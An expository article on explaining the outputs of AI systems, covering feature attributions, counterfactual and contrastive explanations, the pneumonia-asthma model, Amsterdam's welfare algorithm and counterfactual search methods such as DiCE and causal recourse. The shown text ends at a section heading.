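# What a satisfactory explanation of an AI system's output must provide

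## What is being explained, and to whom

Many AI systems that sort people or cases use a model, a rule that a computer has derived from past data to turn inputs into an output. The inputs, called features, may be an applicant's income and debts or the pixels of a scan, and the output may be a probability, a score or a label. Some models are short enough to read, but a deep neural network passes its inputs through millions of numerical weights, and even its designers cannot work out by inspection why it labelled one skin lesion malignant and another benign. Engineers call such a model a black box, and the field of explainable AI tries to make its behaviour understandable to people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces this aim, which is older than the field's name, back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a component for explaining its advice.

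The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, defines explainability in *Managing explanations* (2025) as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. This definition doesn't specify what the human wants to know. People who ask how the model works want a global explanation, which covers its behavior across all inputs, while those who ask why it gave a particular output want a local explanation, which covers only that output and the input that led to it. People also ask whether the output is correct and whether anyone should have used the model at all. An account of the model's workings can't settle those questions by itself, though people often hope it will.

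### One refusal, four explanations

Take a lender who scores every applicant with a formula:

score = 0.5 × income (in thousands of euros) − 2 × missed payments

The lender approves applicants who score 15 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and two missed payments scores 15 − 4 = 11, so the lender refuses.

The global explanation is the formula and the cut-off. Anyone who has both can work out the result for this applicant and every other.

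A feature attribution is a local explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. It needs a baseline because the shares divide up the difference between the output and the baseline's output. Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, who has an income of 40 and one missed payment, and so scores 18. The refused applicant scores 7 points lower, with the lower income accounting for −5 and the extra missed payment for −2.

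A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another output. Here, either of two simple changes would have been enough on its own. The applicant would have scored 15 with an income of 38 (19 − 4 = 15) or with no missed payments.

Now suppose the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me when you approved my neighbour, who has the same income and no missed payments?" This calls for a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this rather than that?" by citing only what makes the difference between the two cases. Here, that is the applicant's missed payments. Income is not part of the explanation because both applicants have the same income, even though the attribution ranked it first.

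All four explanations are true of the same formula and the same refusal, but they differ because they answer different questions. The attribution compares the applicant with an average person, the contrastive answer compares them with the neighbour, and the counterfactuals describe what it would have taken to reach 15.

The trouble starts when someone gives one of these explanations in reply to a question that calls for another. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe a credit refusal in which the attribution ranks income and loan amount highest. The applicant cannot tell from the weights alone whether changing one of these would be enough, or whether even changing both would fail. An attribution for the lender's formula has the same gap. The −2 for missed payments looks like the lesser problem, but a clean record would win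 the loan. Clearing only one of the two missed payments would not, since the score would reach only 13. Another applicant, with an income of 10 and three missed payments, gets −4 for the payments, but even a clean record would leave that person with a score of 5 and no loan.

A local explanation can also mislead a reader who takes it for a global one. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) uses a loan model to show that income can be all that matters for one applicant, in that anyone else with the same income would probably get the same decision, but still be a poor guide to the model's decisions across all applicants. With the lender's formula, an income of 20 caps the score at 10, so the payment record cannot change the decision. With an income of 40, it can, since an applicant with two missed payments gets the loan and one with three is refused.

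### Whether the output is right

The explanations so far concern the formula, and they can all be true even if the formula is wrong about whether the refused applicant would have repaid. Martens and colleagues distinguish two questions a customer might ask, why the system denied the credit and why the customer is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from proxies that do not cause the outcome. They write that even data scientists experienced in causal analysis have trouble separating causes inside the model from causes in the world. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) similarly warn that a feature's contribution to a risk score does not identify a mechanism of disease or a treatment that would work.

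Evidence that an output is correct has to come from testing the model against what later happened. People seem to value accuracy and explanation separately, although which one they put first depends on how a researcher asks. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that when participants in British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable system, 86 to 92 percent preferred accuracy in health care, but they leaned toward explainability in criminal justice. Dermatology patients who weighed several qualities of a system together gave explainability slightly more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6 percent versus 20.6 percent).

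People also made choices before the model scored anyone. A clinician interviewed for *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* asked of one such tool, "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?" The lender's applicant could ask the same question, and none of the formula, the attribution, the counterfactuals or the comparison with the neighbour would answer it. Somebody chose the cutoff, out of caution or a desire for profit, and only that person's reasons would explain it.

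### Five people who ask

Martens and colleagues list five purposes for explaining an AI system, including winning acceptance for it, justifying single decisions and exposing faulty reasoning. These purposes can conflict, because an explanation that reassures people may also stop them from looking for errors. Whether an explanation is satisfactory therefore depends on who is asking and what they have to do next.

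At a Norwegian hospital, clinicians who screen infants for cerebral palsy tried out a model that predicts the risk from a three-minute video. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed the project for 18 months and describe it in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2026). At first, the development team showed the clinicians only the predicted risk, after they had made their own decision about treatment. For the second infant, the prediction was 1 percent. A specialist who had noticed some slightly worrying signs asked whether she could see what in the video had led to that number. The team then built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch. When the model predicted a risk of 8 percent for the third infant, the clinicians went straight to the last half-minute, where the curve rose. They replayed it and pointed at a clenched fist, which can be a sign of the disorder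 but on its own is usually a coincidence. For the eighth infant, the model predicted 76 percent, but the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. The specialist first thought, "What did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the child's movements further. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

The specialist needed a way to compare the prediction with her own judgment, because she would be responsible for the decision. The graph shows when the risk rises but not which movement raised it, so the clenched fist was the clinicians' own interpretation and may not be what the model responded to. The study was also small, with three clinicians and nine infants, and it measured trust, not whether diagnoses improved.

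**A developer.** The team on the same project had expected to provide a different kind of explanation. They felt responsible for the predictions and wanted to know which patterns the model had picked up before they would trust it with infants. That is a global question, and they assumed that the clinicians shared it. One data scientist later conceded that the team had placed its own intentions on the users "without actually asking them". For a developer, the global view is often the right one. If the lender's programmer had typed a plus sign in front of the missed payments, a developer could see the mistake at a glance in the formula. The refused applicant would have been approved with a score of 19 and would have had no reason to ask for an explanation.

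*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that designing explanations for clinicians can shut out patients, whom the decision affects most. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives*, interviewed 18 patients, along with health professionals and developers, about a model that predicts depression after childbirth. The patients generally wanted to see every risk factor behind a score, including those they could not change. Ideally, they also wanted to know how accurate the model was for them individually, and they had trouble understanding why it recommended a mental health referral when the risk was above 30 percent. One feared that a score could lead to a visit from child protection officers. Others were content to leave the matter to their clinician. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient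 information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, ran online focus groups with 42 patients, 31 of whom said it was important for the provider to explain how they had used an AI result to reach a decision. Explaining the model would give these patients at most part of the provider's reasons.

**A refused applicant.** In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used an algorithm in deciding whom to lend to. The office alleged, among other things, that the company's refusal notices were inaccurate and so kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. The settlement document also calls the notices "non-specific" and cites the federal law that governs them. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG settles student loan lender AI based fair lending violations* attributes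 the alleged failure to limitations in the system's design. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) reports that Earnest denied the allegations. According to a textbook chapter, *Human-friendly Explanations*, a refused applicant needs to know how the application differed from a version that would have been approved. The chapter reserves the full list of factors for people who are debugging a model or are legally required to name every influence.

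**An auditor** may need a record of a model's results as well as access to the model. Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, and it was about as open as such a model gets. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read, and gave it 15 features, none of which was gender or nationality. It described the model to the public in the Dutch Algorithm Register and gave journalists code and documents. The journalists then needed a count of right and wrong flags for each group of applicants, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out. The first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city adjusted the training data and the gap nearly closed. In a live pilot in the summer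 of 2023, the bias reversed: the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

No explanation of a single applicant's score could have exposed this, because the bias was in how the errors were distributed across many people. Reading the 15 features did not expose it either. The figures are limited, however, because privacy law kept the individual records from the journalists. The city ran the tests for them and returned totals, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

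In Amsterdam, people also questioned whether it was right to use the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop in March 2022. The council wrote that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone to find them was "disproportionate". It objected two months before the city's analysts found any bias, and its objection would have applied even to a perfectly transparent model. The city ended the pilot in November 2023. One of its data scientists pointed out that this meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased.

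*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that people adopted the viewpoints of roles other than their own and needed both global and local explanations, preferably linked.

### Post-hoc and faithful

Anyone can read the lender's formula. If the lender replaces it with a neural network, the rule is no longer readable, and an explanation has to come from a second procedure, which typically changes the inputs and records what happens to the output. Such an explanation is called post-hoc because it is produced after the fact, for a model that is not readable in itself. Martens and colleagues see an irony in explaining one complicated system by adding another. SHAP, a popular post-hoc method for computing attributions, usually relies on random sampling, so two runs on the same applicant can identify different features as important.

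An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites stable employment when the model doesn't use it. The lender's applicant might well believe this explanation, find a steadier job at the same pay, apply again and score 11.

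Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that post-hoc explanations must be unfaithful to some degree, because one that matched the model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that scientists learn a great deal from idealisations that are literally false. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which post-hoc explanations made users better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs. A more direct reply, for local explanations, is that Rudin's argument applies only to an explanation that stands in for the whole model. "With no missed payments the lender would have approved" is exactly true of the lender's formula and much shorter than it.

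It is easy to check whether a counterfactual explanation is faithful, since anyone with access to the model can change the input and run it again. Many other explanations can't be checked this way, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still describes checking faithfulness as an open problem.

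Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless to its reader. Liao and Vaughan, cited in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), require that an explanation also be understandable to its user and useful for the user's purpose. A correct ranking of 100 features helps a refused loan applicant less than learning that another $200 of income would have been enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack. The explanation that he would have received no warning if he were not male is true, but it gives him nothing to act on. They also observe that "your income is below average" may satisfy a manager reviewing a refusal but fail the applicant who wants to know how to get the loan. With the lender's formula, the average income is 40, but the applicant needed only 38 to be approved.

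## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the 1990s a research project in Pittsburgh aimed to find which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment costs less, and hospitals are risky for people with weak immune systems. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the project's data, which came from 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11 percent of them had died. Each patient's record listed 46 features, such as age, breathing rate and blood test results. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

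One method produced rules that people could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example that rates patients as low risk if they are under 23 and have enough oxygen in their blood. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), another rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

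The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a fixed weight. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. On the 14,199 patients described here, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

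The researchers decided to use logistic regression on patients instead of the network. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They also knew ways to remove the pattern from the network, such as retraining it without the asthma feature, but they worried about what else it might have learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example. If hospitals also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective without anyone knowing.

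Their caution sacrificed little accuracy in this case. Cooper and colleagues compared the death rates among the patients each model rated as likely to survive, and all eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

### Why testing would not have caught it

All the patients in the data had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption explicitly but could not test it with a trial, because sending severely ill people home at random would be unethical. The assumption fails for asthma patients, whose risk in hospital was low because of the care they received there.

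The usual safeguard, testing the outputs against what later happened, fails here. The test patients came from the same hospitals, which treated asthma in the same way, so a prediction of low risk for an asthma patient would usually have counted as correct. But it would have become wrong as soon as doctors used it to send those patients home instead of treating them as before.

### One curve per feature

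Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the same patients with a generalised additive model. A model of this kind computes a score by adding up one term per feature:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each f is a curve. To score a patient, the computer reads the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds the heights to the baseline. It then converts the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−score). A score of 0 means a 50 percent risk of death, and a score of −3 means 4.7 percent. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. In this model, the training program sets each curve's shape from the data, so risk can stay flat up to age 50 and then climb.

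Some effects depend on two features at once. After fitting a curve for each single feature, the program looks for pairs of features that account for part of the remaining error and adds a term for each of the most useful pairs. The pneumonia model included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods.

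The terms together are a global explanation, and a person can look through all of them. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they could not confirm this from the curves. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120, because the hospitals' records listed every normal value as zero.

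An expert can easily correct such a model. Every curve averages zero across the training patients, so the expert can delete the asthma term without shifting the average prediction. The expert can also redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk, but it is harder to decide by how much, because the records don't show what happens to asthma patients without intensive care. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing these curves, sets the asthma effect to the average risk and calls this edit conservative because the risk should arguably be higher.

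### What one patient's doctor would have read

Suppose that a patient with asthma arrives breathing fast, at a hospital that sends people home if their predicted risk is below 5 percent. With invented numbers, the unedited model might compute:

score = −2.2 (baseline) + 0.5 (breathing rate) − 0.4 (asthma) − 0.9 (all other terms) = −3.0

That is a risk of 4.7 percent, so the patient goes home. A feature attribution would show the doctor that fast breathing raised the score by 0.5 and asthma lowered it by 0.4. A counterfactual explanation would be that, without asthma, the predicted risk would have been 6.9 percent and the hospital would have admitted the patient.

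Both explanations are faithful to the model but would be dangerous as medical advice. A doctor who trusted them would send home a patient who needs intensive care, believing that the asthma made this safe.

The model's output depends on 46 features, which don't include treatment, although the patient's survival depends on both the illness and the treatment. Because asthma patients in the records tended to receive intensive care, the model's asthma term includes the benefit of that care. Changing "asthma" from yes to no in the record changes the output but not the patient's condition. Sending the patient home could be fatal, but the output would still be 4.7 percent.

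For this reason *CardioMeta* (2026), which predicts diabetes, hypertension and heart disease, cautions against reading counterfactual explanations causally when the data are observational, that is, collected without an experiment. Working out what would happen to the patient would require a causal model of the illness and its treatment. Some methods for recourse also start from a causal model.

Similar patterns turn up in current models. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* (Habbous, Austin and colleagues, 2026) predicted death within a year for 12.1 million adults in Ontario. Of the 405 people with AIDS, 7.4 percent died, compared with 1 percent of the whole population. Yet when the researchers switched AIDS from absent to present in everyone's record, the average predicted risk fell slightly. They attributed such apparently protective effects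 to residual confounding, meaning influences on survival that the features don't fully capture.

### Where the curves mislead

Even a careful reader can misread an additive model when features are correlated. If two columns of the data were identical, a modeller could add any amount to one curve and subtract it from the other without changing any prediction. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show a milder version of this problem with artificial data whose true formula they knew. A model that used the three features with a direct effect had a typical error of 0.528, and the error was 0.539 when they replaced one of the three with the feature they had generated it from. The two models are almost equally accurate, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them about what drives the result. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts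 several such models instead of one.

The pneumonia data have a correlation of this sort built in. One of the 46 features counts a patient's chronic illnesses, including asthma, so part of asthma's effect on the score appears in that feature's graph. The counterfactual above changed asthma but not that count, so it described a patient who cannot exist.

Adding a feature to a model can even reverse the direction of another feature's curve. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) considers retraining the pneumonia model with an extra feature that is highly correlated with asthma. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk. Its protective curve is specific to a model with these 46 features, so readers shouldn't treat it as a finding about asthma.

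Interactions cause a different problem. In the pneumonia model's term for age and cancer, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Anyone who looked only at the age curve would conclude that being young is always good news. Zhang and colleagues construct an extreme case:

output = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

The single-feature curves both slope downward, but when x₁ and x₂ both go from 1 to 2, the output doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. A model limited to pairs cannot represent effects that need three or more features at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance on data where such interactions dominate, although they remain competitive on tabular data.

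Some models are also too big to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. It had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, and its AUC matched that of boosted trees, an opaque method. They showed the six largest terms for each of three patients instead of going through thousands of graphs.

The strongest predictors in the model overall were counts of recent hospital visits. These explained the first patient's 93 percent predicted risk of returning, since that patient had been admitted 19 times in the past year. The second patient's predicted risk was also about 93 percent, but the six largest terms were all drugs, most of them used in treating cancer, and the doses suggested aggressive chemotherapy. A doctor who knew only the strongest overall predictors would have misidentified the reason for the second patient's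 score. An additive model needs no second procedure to explain an individual prediction, because the patient's position on each curve shows how much that term contributed.

### Pooling many local explanations

An opaque model has no curves to look at, but researchers can compute attributions for many patients and combine them. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) does this for models built from decision trees on three medical datasets, one of which follows 14,407 people for twenty years. A common summary ranks features by the average size of their attributions across all patients, ignoring whether each attribution is positive or negative.

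Without the signs, the ranking could have shown that asthma mattered, but not that it lowered the predicted risk, which was the alarming part. A plot with one dot per patient keeps the sign.

Averages also understate the effects of rare features. Suppose one feature adds 2 points to the score of one patient in a hundred and does nothing for the rest, so its average contribution is 0.02. A feature that moves everyone's score by 0.1 has an average contribution five times as large, even though the rare feature multiplies the odds of dying by more than seven for the patients it affects.

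The attributions are usually estimates. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured the error by applying post-hoc methods to a readable model, whose true ranking of features they could calculate exactly. With 25 samples, a general-purpose version of SHAP produced a ranking that works out to about 86 percent of feature pairs in the right order. With 500 samples, it was about 94 percent. LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, stayed at about 81 percent however many samples it had, and its top ten features included only about six of the true top ten.

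### What a readable model costs

Doctors might accept these losses if opaque models were much more accurate, but the difference now looks small on tabular clinical data. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared how well ten models identified which of 442,067 respondents to an American telephone survey had ever had a heart attack. The readable model was an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model with pairwise terms that Amsterdam used for welfare applications. It reached an AUC of 0.843, and the best opaque model reached 0.844.

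The choice of features mattered about fifty times as much. All ten models had scored around 0.89 while the data still included two features that tend to follow a heart diagnosis, one of them an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease. Removing both lowered every model's score by about 0.05. The researchers had marked these features as suspect before training any models, so they recognized the problem from their knowledge of the data, not from inspecting a model.

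In the Ontario study, the explainable boosting machine again nearly matched the best opaque model, with an AUC of 0.931 against 0.933. The gap was wider on a measure focused on finding the rare deaths (0.268 against 0.281). For tabular data, the evidence mostly favours Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation, though the readable model sometimes performs worse.

A repair does not always require a readable model, either. With a single cut-off, the explainable boosting machine in the heart study detected 89 percent of men's past heart attacks but only 75 percent of women's, and an opaque model had nearly the same gap. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about 4 percentage points, because other features were partial proxies for sex. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the gap to about 1 point by editing the terms and then adjusting the baseline for each sex. Using separate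 cut-offs for men and women reduced it about as much, and this worked on the opaque model too.

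## A refused loan and the smallest change that would have reversed it

Even if a lender's model is opaque, the lender can alter a refused application and run the model again to find out what would have reversed the refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations should give people such explanations for automated decisions, including favourable ones. The explanations were meant to help the person understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change to get a different result in future. Researchers call the steps towards a better result recourse. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining how the model works internally, so a company could explain a decision without publishing its model.

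Many changes might reverse a refusal. For Wachter and colleagues, the ideal explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would do so, and they gave a method for calculating that change.

### Searching for the smallest change

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the training data. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output matches a target. For an applicant with input x, they look for the altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

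λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input and y′ is the output the applicant wanted, so the first term penalizes missing the target. The second term is the distance between the altered input and the original. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

The refused applicant has an income of 30 and two missed payments, which gives a score of 11, and approval requires 15. Suppose only the income can change and each extra thousand euros adds 0.1 to the distance. With λ = 0.1, the sum is smallest at an income of 36, which scores 14 and would still be refused. With λ = 1 the best income is 37.8, and with λ = 10 it is 37.98. The procedure therefore raises λ in steps and searches again each time until the output is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random inputs, because a search that only ever reduces the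 sum can get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest one.

The distance adds up the change in each feature k, divided by that feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To compute it for income, the lender finds the median income in a group of people, then takes the median of their distances from it. For incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90, the median is 40, the distances are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 50, and the MAD is 10. It would still be 10 if the richest person earned 900. Dividing each change by the MAD of the quantity being changed puts euros and missed payments on a common scale, where a change is small if people often differ by that much.

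Summing absolute rather than squared differences tends to concentrate the change in a few features. With a spread of 10 for income and 1 for missed payments, squared differences would give an income 6.9 higher and 0.28 fewer missed payments, a change that is harder to explain and impossible to make.

### How the choice of spread changes the advice

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, each divided by its spread. Raising the income from 30 to 38 has a distance of 8/10 = 0.8. Clearing both missed payments has a distance of 2/1 = 2, and clearing one payment and earning 4 more has a distance of 1/1 + 4/10 = 1.4. The method returns the income of 38 because that change has the smallest distance.

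Now suppose the lender computes the spread from a group of people who all earn nearly the same, and gets 2 for income instead of 10. The change to a higher income then has size 8/2 = 4 and the mixture has size 3, while clearing both payments still has size 2. The method therefore returns the clean record instead of the higher income, as it does whenever the spread of income is below 4.

The applicant, the formula and the cut-off are unchanged. The lender chose the group, and before that it chose to divide by the MAD. *GeCo* (2021), which presents a faster search, uses a different distance that also counts how many features change. It mentions the MAD and the standard deviation as alternative ways to scale a feature when its range is unknown. Wachter and colleagues call their distance a sensible first choice that users should refine for the task, and note that philosophers have long debated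 how to measure closeness between possible worlds without agreeing. Which change counts as "smallest" in a refusal letter therefore depends partly on choices made by whoever wrote the explanation.

Their results show how much this decision matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. A prediction of zero meant an average grade, and they asked what changes would have given each student that prediction. The table compares an unscaled squared distance with the scaled distance above. In both cases, race could only take the two values in the data.

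| Student | Original record | Change with unscaled squared distance | Change with scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grades 3.1, test 39.0, white | grades 1.5, test 38.4 | test 34.0 |
| 2 | grades 3.7, test 48.0, white | grades −1.6, test 45.9 | test 32.4 |
| 3 | grades 3.3, test 28.0, Black | grades 5.3, test 28.9, white | test 33.5, white |
| 4 | grades 2.4, test 28.5, Black | grades 4.8, test 29.4, white | test 35.8, white |
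| 5 | grades 2.7, test 18.3, white | grades 8.4, test 20.6 | test 34.9 |

Without scaling, a one-point change in grades counts as much as a one-point change in test score, although test scores vary far more. The search therefore changes the grades, even to impossible values such as −1.6. With scaling, it leaves the grades unchanged. The choice of scaling would therefore determine whether a student concluded that grades or the test mattered most.

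For both Black students, the answer includes being white, which is evidence that the network's prediction for them depended on race. Race never changes in the white students' answers, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race didn't affect the predictions for them. An unrestricted run, in which the search could give race any number, supports this warning. With 0 for white and 1 for Black, the unscaled version changed the second student's race from 0 to 0.9 and barely changed the grades or the test score.

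The other experiment used a network that scored the diabetes risk of women of Pima heritage from eight features. Wachter and colleagues asked which changes to a woman's features would have given her a score of 0.5, this time keeping every value within the range found in the data. For one woman, an insulin level of 154.3 would have given a score of 0.51. Another needed changes to both glucose and insulin. These answers are short, but as with asthma in the pneumonia model, a doctor can't infer a treatment from them.

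### Several options at once

A single counterfactual can be useless to the person who gets it. An applicant whose salary is fixed by a collective agreement gains little from "earn 38", even though a clean payment record would also have won the loan. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, answered this with a program called DiCE, which searches for a set of counterfactuals that differ from one another. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets out the quantity DiCE minimises, which in words is:

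average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the applicant − λ₂ × diversity

For a set of two options, the diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between them. It is 0 if the options are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. For larger sets, DiCE puts the similarity of every pair, 1/(1 + d), into a square table and takes the table's determinant, which is zero when two rows are the same.

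With the same lender's formula and spreads of 10 and 1, "earn 38" and "clear both payments" are 2.8 apart, so their diversity is 0.93, and their average distance from the applicant is 1.4. "Earn 38" and "earn 39" are only 0.1 apart, with a diversity of 0.17 and an average distance of 0.85. Every option would get the applicant the loan, so the miss is zero. DiCE's default weights are 0.5 for distance and 1 for diversity, which gives the first pair a total of −0.23 and the second 0.25. DiCE chooses the pair with the lower total, so the applicant gets two different options. With a diversity weight of 0.25, the totals become 0.47 and 0.38, so DiCE chooses the second pair and the applicant gets two versions of the same advice.

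*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tested this change of weight on real data and found that it barely affected which features came out as important, with correlations above 0.96. That result holds on average, but it doesn't show that each applicant would get the same options. The tests also measured validity, the share of proposed counterfactuals for which the model gives the other output. Validity was 100 percent on two credit datasets but as low as 68 percent on hospital triage. A provider can catch invalid counterfactuals by running the model on them before sending the letter.

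### Options that could exist and options within reach

The nearest input that flips the output may not describe anything real. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers look for the smallest change to a photograph that alters its label, and they find changes that people can barely see. Wachter and colleagues point out that this is the same search they use to find counterfactuals. They conclude that a counterfactual has to come from a possible world as well as a close one, and that nobody yet knew how to guarantee this for images.

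For tabular data, a method can add conditions to the search. *GeCo* requires a counterfactual to be feasible and plausible as well as close. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes MACE, which lets experts add facts they know about the subject, such as that nobody has a negative grade average. MACE also works with any model, whereas the searches of Wachter and Mothilal need one whose output changes smoothly with its input.

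Requiring a counterfactual to be plausible can leave some people without one. The method FACE looks for a route through regions where the data contain real people. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) compared it with DiCE on records of credit-card default, using a logistic regression model. DiCE found a valid counterfactual for everyone, but the average path to it had a length of 35.3. FACE's paths averaged 5.6, but it succeeded for only 54 percent of people. The paper's own method, which gives directions one step at a time, reached the other output for everyone, with a path length of 7.2 over about seven steps.

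A suggested change may describe a plausible person and still be impossible for the applicant to make. The diabetes network, for example, used age and number of pregnancies, which nobody can lower. *DECE* (2020) summarises work by Ustun and colleagues, who examined which changes are feasible and built a tool for linear models. The tool uses integer programming, a technique for optimising over whole-number choices, so it can avoid suggesting that an applicant clear 0.28 of a missed payment.

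Leaving out traits people can't change makes the advice more practical, but it also removes evidence of whether the prediction depends on them. If Wachter and colleagues had barred their search from altering race, the two Black students would have received advice only about test scores. That would help a student who wants a better result next year, but it would hide the strongest ground for contesting the prediction.

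### When one change brings another

The searches so far change some features and hold the rest still. In life, a person who gets a raise usually saves more too. Karimi and colleagues build this into the search in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020). Their artificial example has two features, which can be read as salary and savings, and a lender that approves people when

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

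In the simulated world, savings equal 0.3 × salary plus an amount that varies from person to person. Consider someone with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, whose total is 200,000. If savings stay the same, this person needs a raise of 25,000, or 33 percent. Increasing savings by 5,000, or 20 percent, would also be enough, and appears to take less effort if effort is measured by percentage change. But a raise of 10,000 also increases savings by 3,000, which adds another 15,000 to the total, so a raise of 13 percent is enough and takes less effort than increasing savings by 20 percent.

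*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines this form of recourse as the least demanding set of interventions that leads to the favourable output, and notes that the resulting input need not be the nearest counterfactual. Side effects can also work against the applicant. If the refused applicant took a better job far away, earned 38 and missed one more payment because of moving costs, the score would be 19 − 6 = 13.

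Someone has to know how the features affect each other, however. Karimi and colleagues knew the equations in their artificial example because they had written them. A lender would have to estimate them, and the applicant would suffer from any error. If savings rose by only 0.1 euros for each extra euro of salary, the raise of 10,000 would bring the total to 215,000 and lead to a second refusal. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They also wanted to help people contest decisions. Someone checking a record for mistakes can reasonably treat each entry separately, since a clerk who mistypes the salary doesn't change the savings. Their argument is sound for finding errors but weaker for advising people what to do. Whether an explanation stays true when other features change is a separate mathematical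 question.

### Ranges instead of single points

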